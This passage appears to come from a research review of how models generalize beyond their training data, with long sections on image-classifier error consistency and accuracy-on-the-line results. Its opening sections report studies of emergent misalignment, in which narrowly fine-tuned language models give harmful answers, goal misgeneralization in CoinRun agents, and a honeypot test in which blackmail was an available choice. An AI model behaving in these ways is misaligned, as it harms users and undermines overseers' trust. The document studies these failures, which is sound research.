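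The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment but found it highly sensitive to minor features of the training data. When a few good examples seemed to reverse it almost at once, this was largely because their responses differed in length from the bad ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially with the judge and the threshold, even for identical answers. It also surveys explanations and finds no agreement on whether fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned character that the model already had, teaches it the intent that the data imply, or causes misalignment because of how training works.

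### The moved coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

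The number of coins collected is a poor measure of whether an agent is seeking the coin. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the standard agent probably ran into most of its coins by chance.

Langosco et al. trained other agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly improved behaviour when the coin was moved. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was also enough. Langosco et al. measured competence in distribution as the share of training levels in which an agent died or got stuck. This shows that the agents could play the game, but not that they made the same moves.

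Two parts of the same agent also learned different rules: the actor, which chooses the moves, and the critic, which estimates future reward. Over 950 images, the critic's estimate was highest at the end of the level, and the coin did not significantly affect it. Langosco et al. then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave the highest value to standing just in front of the wall, but the actor kept moving right through it in all 114 cases. A solid wall hid this conflict because it stopped the actor where the critic's estimate was highest.

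Langosco et al. also proposed a way to tell pursuit of the wrong goal from a simple breakdown. Let $\tau$ be the sequence of states and actions that an agent produces, and let $\eta(R)$ be the prior weight of a possible goal $R$. The probability of $\tau$ under goal-directed behaviour is

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R).$$

A similar sum over policies without a goal gives $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward on shifted inputs and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. In a small grid world, a policy that headed for the goal's old position had a negative log probability of 14.1 under $p_{\text{agt}}$ and 30 under $p_{\text{dev}}$. For a policy that got stuck when its starting position changed, the values were 72 and 69. This partly answers the worry that behaviour far from the training data is arbitrary,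 but the calculation requires a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical outside toy settings.

### Differences that the score did not record

The models in these experiments may already have differed on the trained task in ways that the score did not measure. If so, the shifted inputs only magnified a difference that was already detectable on the trained task.

This is quite plausible for Claude. The honeypot score measures whether the model misbehaved, not why it refused. In training, refusals with ethical reasoning worked much better than refusals alone, so the reasons clearly mattered. After the advice training, Claude's written reasoning went through its options and rejected blackmail on principle. If the model trained on test-like dilemmas gave less thorough reasons for the same choices, the transcripts would have been enough to tell the two models apart without the audit.

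Comparing the insecure and educational models has a more basic problem, because they learned the same answers to different requests. The insecure model learned to add flaws nobody asked for. The educational model was trained on no such examples, so the two may well differ on an ordinary coding request, which is in distribution for the insecure model. Comparing the insecure and secure models is no better, because they learned opposite answers to the same requests.

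Even Schreiber and Goldstein's matched copies may differ in distribution. A coding test measures whether the code is insecure, but the training loss also depends on the probability the model gives each token of the expected answer, so two copies with equal coding scores could have different losses. Zhang and colleagues found that in most cases misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as the loss on the narrow training data fell, so the copy with the lower loss would tend to be more misaligned. But a close fit to narrow data cannot be the whole cause, since Wang and colleagues' models also learned narrow sets of correct advice without becoming misaligned.

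The objection is weakest for the coin experiment. When the coin is always at the end, going right and going to the coin require nearly the same moves, so a finer score would show little difference between them. The agents trained with some randomly placed coins behaved better, but they had seen examples that the standard agent had not. Their improvement therefore shows the effect of adding informative examples, not two ways of generalizing from the same data.

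Testing the objection would require comparing the models on each input from the trained task, using their probabilities or full responses as well as their scores. For the insecure and educational models, this would mean giving each model both kinds of coding request. If the models differed on these requests, a developer could detect the problem without leaving the training distribution, but could not predict from the coding differences alone that one model also gives harmful answers to questions about money or boredom.

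## Comparing image classifiers with one another and with people

People can classify the same images as a network, so researchers can compare a network's errors with those of people and of other networks. Most of these studies measure error consistency, which is 0 when two observers, human or network, err independently and 1 when they are right and wrong on the same images.

### Networks agree with one another more than with people

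In the 2020 paper that introduced error consistency, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They used three sets of shifted images, each classified by ten people: 1,280 cue-conflict images (which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another), 160 line drawings made with an edge detector, and 160 black silhouettes. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair.

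| Images | People, average accuracy | Networks, range of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict (shape counts as correct) | 78% | 12% to 27% |
| Line drawings | 87% | 14% to 38% |
| Silhouettes | 75% | 24% to 56% |

On all three sets, the networks were more consistent with one another than people were with one another. Average consistency between networks ranged from 0.48 to 0.67 across the sets. The most consistent pair scored 0.793 on the line drawings, although one network had 18 layers and the other had 121 and a different pattern of connections. On the cue-conflict images, people had a consistency of 0.331 with one another but only 0.068 with ResNet-50. CORnet-S, whose designers modelled it on the primate visual system and gave it feedback connections, was no more consistent with people (0.066) and was highly consistent with ResNet-50 (0.711).

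Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies. This is plausible, but the gap in accuracy exaggerates the contrast between the consistency scores. ResNet-50 classified 18% of the cue-conflict images correctly, and people 78%. At those accuracies, their average consistency could not have exceeded about 0.12, even if people had correctly classified every image that ResNet-50 did. The observed consistency was 0.068, more than half of that maximum.

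One can also convert the scores into conditional accuracies. A person was right on roughly 90% of the images that ResNet-50 got right and 75% of those it got wrong. A person was right on roughly 85% of the images that another person got right and 52% of those the other person got wrong. People were therefore much more likely to fail on an image that another person got wrong than on one that ResNet-50 got wrong. But the accuracy gap itself is the best evidence that people and the networks use different strategies on these images, since it shows that people follow shape and the networks mostly do not.

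Training on images with altered textures narrowed the gap. Stylized-ImageNet replaces the texture of each photograph with the style of a painting, so texture predicts the label poorly. As the networks' tendency to choose shape over texture rose from 21% to 35% and then 81%, their consistency with people rose from 0.068 to 0.098 and then 0.195. Part of this rise must come from higher accuracy, because the shape counts as the correct answer.

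Higher accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs predicted more human-like errors on the silhouettes, where it explained about a quarter of the variance in consistency. It did not predict more human-like errors on the cue-conflict images or line drawings.

### Which changes in training matter

In 2021, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, by Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, reported a much larger comparison of 52 models on 17 sets of shifted images. Five sets each involved a single change: sketches, stylised images, line drawings, silhouettes and cue conflicts. The other twelve involved distortions such as blur, noise, low contrast, rotation and false colour, most of them at several strengths. Ninety people gave 85,120 responses in a darkened laboratory. Several people classified the same images so that the researchers could compare individual errors.

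The models differed in architecture, training objective and amount of training data, which ranged from about one million to 940 million images. The table lists some of them, with accuracy and error consistency averaged over the 17 sets.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 1 million | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised (MoCoV2) | 1 million | 57% | 0.18 |
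| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 1 million | 50% | 0.24 |
| ViT-L, a vision transformer | 1 million | 71% | 0.22 |
| BiT, a ResNet-101 of standard width | 14 million | 67% | 0.25 |
| CLIP, trained to match images with text | 400 million | 71% | 0.28 |
| Noisy Student, trained largely on machine-made labels | 300 million | 83% | 0.17 |

Self-supervised models learn features without labels, and adversarial training uses images altered to fool the model. In a regression over all 52 models, a larger training set was the clearest predictor of consistency with people. Transformers scored slightly higher than convolutional networks, and the training objective had no significant effect on its own. Klein and colleagues' confidence intervals showed that gaps of one or two hundredths between models mean little. People are clearly more consistent with one another than the models are with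 people.

The amount of training data alone does not explain CLIP's high score, since Noisy Student had nearly as much and scored lower than a standard ResNet-50. To test whether CLIP had benefited from better labels, Geirhos and colleagues used it to relabel ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the result, but this model was no more robust than one trained on the original labels. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's objective did poorly on the shifted images, so the benefit seems to depend on combining that objective with a transformer.

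On the sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue conflicts and blurred images, people were more accurate than the models, and a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its consistency with people. On the other twelve sets, the best models were more accurate than people, and the more accurate models did not make more human-like errors.

Unlike the 2021 study, the 2020 study found no link between accuracy and consistency on line drawings or cue conflicts. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the 2020 study related consistency to accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and all its networks did poorly on both shifted sets. The 2021 study used accuracy on the shifted images themselves and included much better models.

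Both patterns in the 2021 data may also follow partly from arithmetic. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) points out that a classifier can reach the highest consistency with people only if its accuracy is close to theirs. A gain in accuracy therefore raises the highest consistency a model could reach if the model is less accurate than people, but lowers it if the model is already more accurate. This may partly explain Noisy Student's low score, and the strong relation on the five sets need not mean that better models had adopted a human strategy.

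Why do such different networks make the same errors? Geirhos and colleagues suggested that models trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts, whatever their architecture. If so, changing the training data should separate two models more than changing the architecture does. A network too restricted to learn the usual shortcuts should also stand apart. In the supplement to the paper, they compared a standard ResNet-50 with four other networks:

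| Compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Stylised | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, another convolutional network | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ViT-S, a vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50 with Stylized-ImageNet as its training data | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| BagNet-9, restricted to small image patches | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

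Changing the data lowered consistency more than changing the architecture did on all five sets, with averages of 0.31 for the retrained ResNet-50, 0.66 for VGG-16 and 0.53 for the transformer. The difference on silhouettes is too small to be reliable, because that set has only 160 images and each score is uncertain by about ±0.1. The comparison on stylised images is also uneven, because those images are in distribution for the retrained network. It is probably much more accurate on them, and unequal accuracy limits consistency. Still, the pattern fits an earlier finding by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues that models differed more when their training data differed than when only their architecture did.

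### Images that every model gets right or wrong

In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) offer another explanation for the agreement between networks: most images in an ordinary test set are too easy or too hard to reveal differences between them. They trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, then repeated the training with one change at a time, such as different initial weights, data order, learning rate, batch size, optimiser or architecture (DenseNet-121). Error consistency with the original network was around 0.7 whatever they changed, and a new architecture made about as little difference as random variation in the hardware.

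Thirteen of these networks, about 69% accurate on average, were unanimously right on 48.2% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and unanimously wrong on 14.3%. If every image were equally hard and the networks erred independently, all thirteen would be right on less than 1% of the images and all would be wrong on almost none.

The pattern was similar for 11 models that Meding and colleagues chose to be as different as possible. These included CLIP, a vision transformer, a self-supervised model, a recurrent network, a heavily compressed network and one that uses only local image features. Meding and colleagues call an image "trivial" if all the models get it right and "impossible" if all get it wrong, although one passage in the paper allows a single exception. They found that 46.0% of the images were trivial and 11.5% impossible, which leaves 42.5% on which one model could be right and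 another wrong. Models can still differ on the impossible images by choosing different wrong labels, but error consistency does not measure this.

Only a small share of the impossible images are mislabelled. People can often tell that the rest are hard for networks. Shown one trivial and one impossible image, nine observers correctly picked the one that is easier for networks 81.4% of the time. In a second experiment, average model accuracy was 61% on images that people judged to show objects in a normal way and 34% on those they judged very odd. Accuracy was also lower when a picture had no clear main object.

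Meding and colleagues then removed the trivial and impossible images from the test set without retraining any model or shifting any input. Many pairs of models that had seemed very similar now had a consistency close to zero.

Consistency falls because removing the images that every network gets right or every network gets wrong concentrates the existing differences in a smaller set, without revealing new ones. Two networks that are each 69% accurate and have a consistency of 0.7 differ in correctness on about 13% of all images. For the thirteen ResNet-18 variants, the removed images make up 62.5% of the test set, and no two networks differ in correctness on any of them. All the differences are therefore in the remaining 37.5%, where the two networks differ on 34% of the images and their consistency is about 0.3.

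Using the same models to decide which images to remove also lowers consistency. With only two models, the procedure would leave only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The effect is much weaker with eleven models, but it would be cleaner to select images with one group of models and compare a different group on them.

Meding and colleagues contrast their result with underspecification because they find that models behave very similarly, whereas D'Amour and colleagues stressed hidden differences. The two sets of measurements hardly conflict on ordinary ImageNet images. The ResNet-50 runs of D'Amour and colleagues gave different labels to 16.0% of the images, which is close to the 13% calculated above, and part of the gap arises because the 16.0% also counts different wrong labels. The same amount of disagreement seems small when expressed as an error consistency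 of 0.7, but large to someone who wants to know how many decisions will change.

### Does a shift do more than adjust difficulty?

If easy images hide differences between models, a shift might reveal those differences simply by making the images harder. The design of LAION-C, the set of artificial distortions described earlier, is partly based on this idea. Li and colleagues tuned its five levels of distortion from almost no difficulty to a level at which either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess. For nine models pretrained on the same web images, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C and about 10 on other out-of-distribution sets. The larger figure may include variation between levels as well as between models, so it is not clear how much better LAION-C separates the models.

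Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, however. The line drawings separated a standard ResNet-50 from the ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet better than the silhouettes did, with a consistency of 0.10 compared with 0.67. If middling difficulty were all that mattered, the silhouettes should have separated them better, because the standard network is right on 54% of the silhouettes and 14% of the line drawings. Unequal accuracy may have lowered the consistency score on line drawings, but a large accuracy gap there would itself be a difference between the networks, and it would largely not show up on silhouettes.

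The earlier example of the colour model and the shape model supports the same conclusion. Blurring a picture of a red circle may make it harder for both models to classify, but its colour and shape still both indicate "circle". If colour and shape never conflict in a test set, selecting pictures by difficulty will not tell the two models apart.

Models may still behave alike on shifted inputs. Meding and colleagues consider out-of-distribution testing insufficient on its own, because the consistency between networks in the 2020 study was closer to perfect than to chance on two of the three shifted sets, and just below the halfway point on the third. Shifted sets may also contain many trivial and impossible images. Meding and colleagues recommend using shifted inputs together with test sets of more balanced difficulty.

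### Ordering shifts by human difficulty

The strength settings of different distortions are not comparable. Nothing in the numbers themselves indicates how much blur is equivalent to a given loss of contrast. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put them on a common scale by measuring how much each one lowers human accuracy. They reanalysed 14 of the 17 image sets from the 2021 study, treating each strength of each distortion as a separate condition. If $a$ is a person's accuracy, let $l = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. The score of a distorted condition is then

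$$\Delta = \frac{\bar l_{d}-\bar l_{ud}}{s_{ud}},$$

where $\bar l_d$ and $\bar l_{ud}$ are the averages for distorted and undistorted images, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation for undistorted images. The undistorted average was 2.14, or about 89% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that lowered human accuracy to 80% would therefore score about −2.7, and one that lowered it to 50% about −7.6.

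Statistical clustering divided these scores into four groups: reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD. People were only guessing in the extreme group, so Xu and colleagues left it out of the model comparison. Grouping by difficulty also described human errors better than grouping by type of distortion. People's mistakes on two mildly distorted sets tended to resemble each other even when one set was noisy and the other had low contrast.

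Here "out-of-distribution" refers to a fall in human accuracy. The scale is useful for comparing models with people, but it does not measure how far an input is from any model's training data. A distortion that people find easy can be entirely new to a model, and a model's training images can include many distortions that people find hard.

Xu and colleagues then compared 31 models with people using error consistency and misclassification agreement. The latter is Cohen's kappa applied to the categories two observers choose for images they both get wrong, so it measures whether they make the same mistakes. The researchers averaged the two measures and divided the result by the same average between people.

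Which models were closest to people depended on how difficult the images were. On near-OOD images, convolutional networks and vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from images paired with text, were closer to people than vision transformers were. On far-OOD images, vision transformers roughly matched the vision-language models, and both were closer to people than convolutional networks were. Under heavy blur or noise, error consistency between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero.

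This complicates the 2021 finding that transformers are slightly more consistent with people overall. An average over all distortion strengths depends on how many mild and severe conditions it includes, and it can hide a reversal between them. The two studies also tested different models, so the reversal may not explain the whole difference.

Training data, rather than architecture, could explain the change in ranking. Most of the transformers and convolutional networks were trained on ImageNet, while the vision-language models were trained on much larger datasets. Differences in accuracy may also have lowered some scores, and dividing by the agreement between people does not correct for that.

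### Have any models reached human consistency?

According to Xu and colleagues, no model they tested comes close to the agreement between people. *More Accurate, Less Human*, published later in 2026, reports that a few models do, at least on silhouettes. It compares 45 models, 23 of them commercial, with the ten people in the 2020 study. Of these models, 34 were more accurate than people, and four of the 34 also matched or exceeded the average consistency between people, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The median for the other 30 was 78% of the human average.

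Xu and colleagues tested image classifiers and older vision-language models on many distortions, whereas the other study's four successful models are recent commercial ones tested on only 80 silhouettes, so their scores are imprecise. The silhouettes have also been public for years, so they may no longer be out of distribution for these models. A model that matches people on silhouettes may not match them on blur or noise.

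Even on the silhouettes, accuracy did not reliably predict how human-like a model's errors were. In 37% of model pairs, the more accurate model had the less human-like errors. SigLIP and CLIP both learn by matching images with text, but SigLIP was more accurate than people and shared little of their pattern of errors, while CLIP was about as accurate as people and its errors agreed with theirs nearly as much as people's errors agree with one another's.

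Preprocessing a model's input images can affect its consistency with people as much as training does. When Wolff and colleagues blurred the test images from the 2021 study, a large CLIP model's consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, with no change to its weights. That gain is larger than the difference between the standard ResNet-50 and CLIP in the 2021 comparison. The previous record, 0.31, was set by Imagen, an image generator that researchers had adapted for classification. Those researchers had suggested that learning to generate images might make its errors more human. But Imagen also shrinks its inputs to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When Wolff and colleagues shrank CLIP's inputs in the same way and enlarged them again, its consistency rose to 0.35.

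They attribute the improvement to human vision being less sensitive to fine detail when an image appears for only 200 milliseconds. A loss of accuracy may also have contributed by bringing the CLIP model closer to the human level, since without blurring it was right on 78% of the images, compared with 71% to 73% for people. In either case, the original model's consistency was low partly because it received detail that people could not use in the time they had, and not only because of the features it had learned.

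## When in-distribution results predict out-of-distribution results

For many shifts, a model's score on the ordinary test set predicts its score on the shifted inputs almost exactly, and how often two networks agree on the test set predicts how often they agree on the shifted inputs just as closely. In those cases, testing on shifted inputs adds little information. Many of the experiments described so far used shifts that researchers chose because they expected models to have trouble with them, so these experiments are a biased sample for judging how often shifted inputs are informative.

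### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models in *Accuracy on the Line*, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to vision transformers. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted inputs against its accuracy on the in-distribution test set. For many shifts, the points fell close to a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variance among 219 models tested on ImageNetV2, 99.0% among 790 models tested on foggy CIFAR-10 images, and 98.4% among 162 models tested on satellite images from later years than the training images. On CIFAR-10, training for longer, changing the hyperparameters or using only part of the training data moved models only along the line.

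The fit is best after a probit transform of both axes. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The probit of an accuracy $a$ is $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, which is 0 for an accuracy of 50%, about 1 for 84% and about 2 for 97.7%. The transform stretches the ends of the scale, so the step from 98% to 99% is about eleven times as long as the step from 50% to 51%. This makes sense because the first step halves the number of errors and the second hardly changes it. With slope $m$ and intercept $b$, the line is

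$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{OOD}}) = m\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{ID}}) + b.$$

Miller and colleagues also describe an artificial case in which such a line must appear. Two classes form Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, with centres at $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and $-\boldsymbol{\mu}$. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by $\alpha$ and the spread of the clouds by $\gamma$, and moves the centres in a random direction. For linear classifiers chosen independently of that direction, the line has slope $\alpha/\gamma$ and intercept 0, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given classifier's weights, so the move barely affects that classifier's accuracy. The argument fails if someone picks the direction after inspecting the models.

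### Agreement on the line

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) compared hundreds of networks on more than 20 benchmarks and found a similar pattern in how often two networks agree. Where accuracy followed a line closely, agreement did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. On the other benchmarks, neither followed a line closely. The table gives the slope, intercept and $R^2$ for some of these shifts.

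| Shifted inputs | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946, −0.309, 0.997 | 0.972, −0.274, 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10.2, a new copy of CIFAR-10 | 0.768, −0.287, 0.999 | 0.839, −0.226, 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834, −0.228, 0.995 | 0.870, −0.239, 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762, −0.289, 0.974 | 0.766, −0.266, 0.974 |
| Satellite images | 0.952, −0.163, 0.998 | 0.954, −0.121, 0.995 |
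| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 0.700, −0.037, 0.738 | 0.411, −0.094, 0.424 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 0.373, 0.046, 0.263 | 0.381, 0.075, 0.226 |

Among the well-fitted shifts, the slopes of the accuracy and agreement lines differed significantly only for CIFAR-10.2. The pattern holds for pairs with different architectures and for pairs of checkpoints from one training run, so it extends beyond Jiang and colleagues' earlier finding that two models trained with the same recipe disagree about as often as each makes errors. It seems specific to neural networks. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers follow the same accuracy line as networks, but their agreement follows a different line or none.

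Agreement can be measured without labels, so one can estimate the slope and intercept of the agreement line from unlabelled shifted inputs and use them to predict a network's accuracy on those inputs. Where agreement did follow a line, the method of Baek and colleagues had an average error of at most 2 percentage points.

To see what the line implies for comparing models, take an invented shift with slope 0.9 and intercept −0.8, which is harsher than any of the well-fitted shifts in the table. One pair of networks agrees on 95% of ordinary inputs and another pair on 93%. Under the shift, their agreement becomes

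$$\Phi(0.9\times 1.645-0.8)=\Phi(0.68)\approx 75\%, \qquad \Phi(0.9\times 1.476-0.8)=\Phi(0.53)\approx 70\%.$$

The gap grows from 2 percentage points to 5, but the order stays the same. In probit units the gap shrinks slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The percentage gap grows because both scores are now closer to 50%, where a probit unit covers more percentage points. On a shift like this, out-of-distribution inputs magnify differences that the ordinary test set already shows, but do not reveal new ones.

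The magnification reduces the number of inputs needed to detect a gap between pairs. If we measured each pair on its own random sample, a gap of the expected size would become significant at the 5% level with about 600 shifted inputs per pair, compared with about 1,100 ordinary ones. The line is also more informative than the density-ratio bound, which only limits how far disagreement can rise. But it predicts only the rate of disagreement, not which shifted inputs the networks disagree on or why.

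### Similar models stay in order

Recht and colleagues had already noticed the linear trend on their new copies of ImageNet and CIFAR-10. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) explains the trend by the similarity of models' predictions.

Suppose three models are 60%, 70% and 80% accurate, and each gets right everything that the less accurate ones get right. The inputs then fall into four groups: 60% that all three get right, 10% that only the better two get right, 10% that only the best gets right, and 20% that none gets right. If the models stay nested in this way, a shift in distribution changes only the sizes of the groups. On a plot of shifted accuracy against ordinary accuracy, the three points lie on a straight line exactly when the two 10% groups grow or shrink by the same factor. The inputs that all three models get right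 or all three get wrong don't affect whether the points lie on a line, because changing their share moves every point up or down equally. Meding and colleagues found that well over half of ImageNet's validation images are of these two kinds.

Real models are only roughly nested. Mania and Sra measured the departure from nesting as the share of inputs that the less accurate of two models gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models, this share was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs. They also compared how often each pattern of right and wrong answers among three models occurred on ImageNet and on ImageNetV2. A pattern with probability $p$ on ImageNet had a probability between $0.69p-0.005$ and $1.38p+0.008$ on ImageNetV2.

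The explanation holds only if the models are similar and the shift is mild. Without a limit on the shift, three perfectly nested models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% could score 50%, 90% and 90% after the shift. If the models erred independently, a shift within the limits measured for ImageNetV2 could change their accuracies to 65%, 57% and 83%, making the middle model the worst.

The line is therefore evidence only about models with similar predictions, and mild shifts might still separate models with dissimilar ones. Mania and Sra note that CLIP was the only model at the time with improved robustness on ImageNetV2. They guess that its predictions were unlike those of earlier models, but do not test this. They also do not explain why the other models are so similar. The shared shortcuts proposed by Geirhos and colleagues are one possible explanation.

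### Shifts that break the line

The tissue images in the table come from Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset whose test images are from a hospital that contributed no training data. Miller and colleagues found that among models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals, accuracy on the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The variation remained large after they averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs. Stronger data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

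Even simple noise can weaken the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. When Miller and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, $R^2$ was only 0.44. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. Their Gaussian model predicts this difference, because in that model the relationship is linear if the shift rescales the data's covariance but not if the shift changes the covariance's shape.

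#### Rankings that change with the shift

Hu and colleagues also ranked the six networks in their experiment on faces and hair colour. They report that the rankings barely matched when the test faces had new hair colours or familiar hair colours paired differently with the labels, but almost matched when the shift combined both changes in a less extreme form. Rank correlations calculated from their accuracies give a somewhat different picture:

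| Shift | Rank correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|
| New hair colours | 0.66 |
| Familiar hair colours paired differently with the labels | −0.03 |
| Milder combination of both | 0.94 |

New hair colours left much of the order intact, although only two of the six networks kept their exact rank. Re-pairing the colours destroyed the order. VGG11, for example, had the lowest ordinary accuracy but the second-highest accuracy after re-pairing. The original ranking was fragile, because there were only six networks and their ordinary accuracies all lay between 98.7% and 99.8%. The contrast still fits Mania and Sra's explanation, since swapping a cue's meaning is not a mild shift.

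#### Better in distribution, worse outside it

Models that do better in distribution can also do worse out of distribution. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks pretrained with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each on Camelyon17, using ten seeds and one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, longer retraining raised accuracy on the hospitals in the training data and lowered it on the new hospital.

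The differences in in-distribution accuracy were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained classifiers with a penalty for relying on each other's features. These classifiers covered a wider range of accuracies, which made the trade-off clear. As in-distribution accuracy increased, accuracy on data from the new hospital first rose, then fell. The two accuracies were also inversely related, to varying extents, on four of five other datasets.

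They attribute the reversal to shortcuts. In a linear model, they prove that using one more shortcut can lower the loss in distribution and raise it on shifted data. Mild shifts leave most features useful, so models with higher in-distribution accuracy also tend to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. Larger shifts make more features misleading, which can weaken or reverse this relationship. Under extreme shifts, no model does well.

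Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of several datasets in which a majority group made up, for example, 90% of the training data and a minority group 10%. In the shifted test, each group made up half. If $A$ and $B$ are a model's accuracies on the majority and minority, then

$$a_{\text{ID}} = 0.9A+0.1B, \qquad a_{\text{OOD}} = 0.5A+0.5B.$$

Suppose one model scores 90% on the majority and 60% on the minority, and another scores 92% and 50%. The second scores higher on the ordinary test (87.8% against 87%) but lower on the shifted test (71% against 75%). In the experiments, majority and minority accuracy followed a curve instead of a line. The curve bent more when the training data contained a stronger shortcut, and in some ranges higher majority accuracy consistently came with lower minority accuracy.

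Shortcuts also undermine the label-free method of Baek and colleagues. Liang and colleagues found that predictions based on agreement systematically overestimated accuracy on shifted data when shortcuts were present, probably because networks that rely on the same shortcut agree even when they are wrong.

#### When memorised errors matter

Wrong labels in the training data can turn the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy from positive to negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was a shortcut to the label. Without label noise, the two accuracies rose together despite the shortcut. With 50% label noise, models that fitted every training label showed a negative correlation, while models that did not fit them all showed a positive but weaker one.

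Sanyal and colleagues give a theoretical account for linear classifiers. A classifier that memorises wrong labels can give weight to many irrelevant features. If a shift moves those features against their weights, the small effects add up and push correctly classified inputs over the decision boundary. In a simulation with label noise, more training data raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy under the shift, because there were also more wrong labels to memorise.

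#### Do benchmarks include the harmful shifts?

The linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy may be common in benchmarks partly because of how researchers build them. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks meant to test for reliance on shortcuts contain no shift that makes a shortcut harmful. On such a benchmark, using a shortcut does not lower a model's out-of-distribution accuracy.

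Averaging over different kinds of input can also produce a line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used shifted test sets for subsets on which the positive relation breaks down, and found some. These subsets were semantically coherent, meaning that their images shared recognisable content. This matters because a search through enough subsets would probably turn up exceptions by chance. A good fit over a whole test set therefore does not guarantee that models keep their order on each kind of input within it.

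The slope of the line also varies between shifts. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to produce images of ImageNet objects under 23 shifts. Placing objects in water and under studio lighting lowered average accuracy by similar amounts, but accuracy on the water images rose much more steeply with in-distribution accuracy. Changes in lighting generally had flatter slopes than changes in background. A flatter slope shrinks the accuracy differences between models, so some shifts make models look more alike.

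### Which models are in the plot?

A high $R^2$ depends on the range of models as well as on the shift. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the shifted accuracies that the line predicts, and $r$ the standard deviation of the actual accuracies around it. Then

$$R^2=\frac{s^2}{s^2+r^2}.$$

Suppose that $r$ is always 1 percentage point. The same shift then gives very different results for different collections of models:

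| Models in the plot | $s$, in points | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weak to strong | 15 | 0.996 |
| Similar accuracy | 1 | 0.50 |
| Nearly equal accuracy | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Including weak models can thus produce an impressive fit that doesn't help in choosing between two good ones. Keeping only the most accurate models can instead hide a correlation. Teney and colleagues criticise a study that tuned every model for ordinary accuracy, obtained 98% to 99% each time, and reported no correlation with shifted accuracy. Selecting models this way left almost no variation in ordinary accuracy, so the study could not show whether the two were correlated.

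Selection can hide an inverse relation too. When Teney and colleagues kept only the Camelyon17 classifiers retrained for ten epochs and pooled all the pretraining seeds, the falling trends disappeared. The points formed a vertical line because in-distribution accuracy was nearly equal across models, while accuracy on data from the new hospital varied widely. An earlier large study had reported the same pattern. Including many architectures in a plot does not prevent this problem, because different architectures often learn similar rules.

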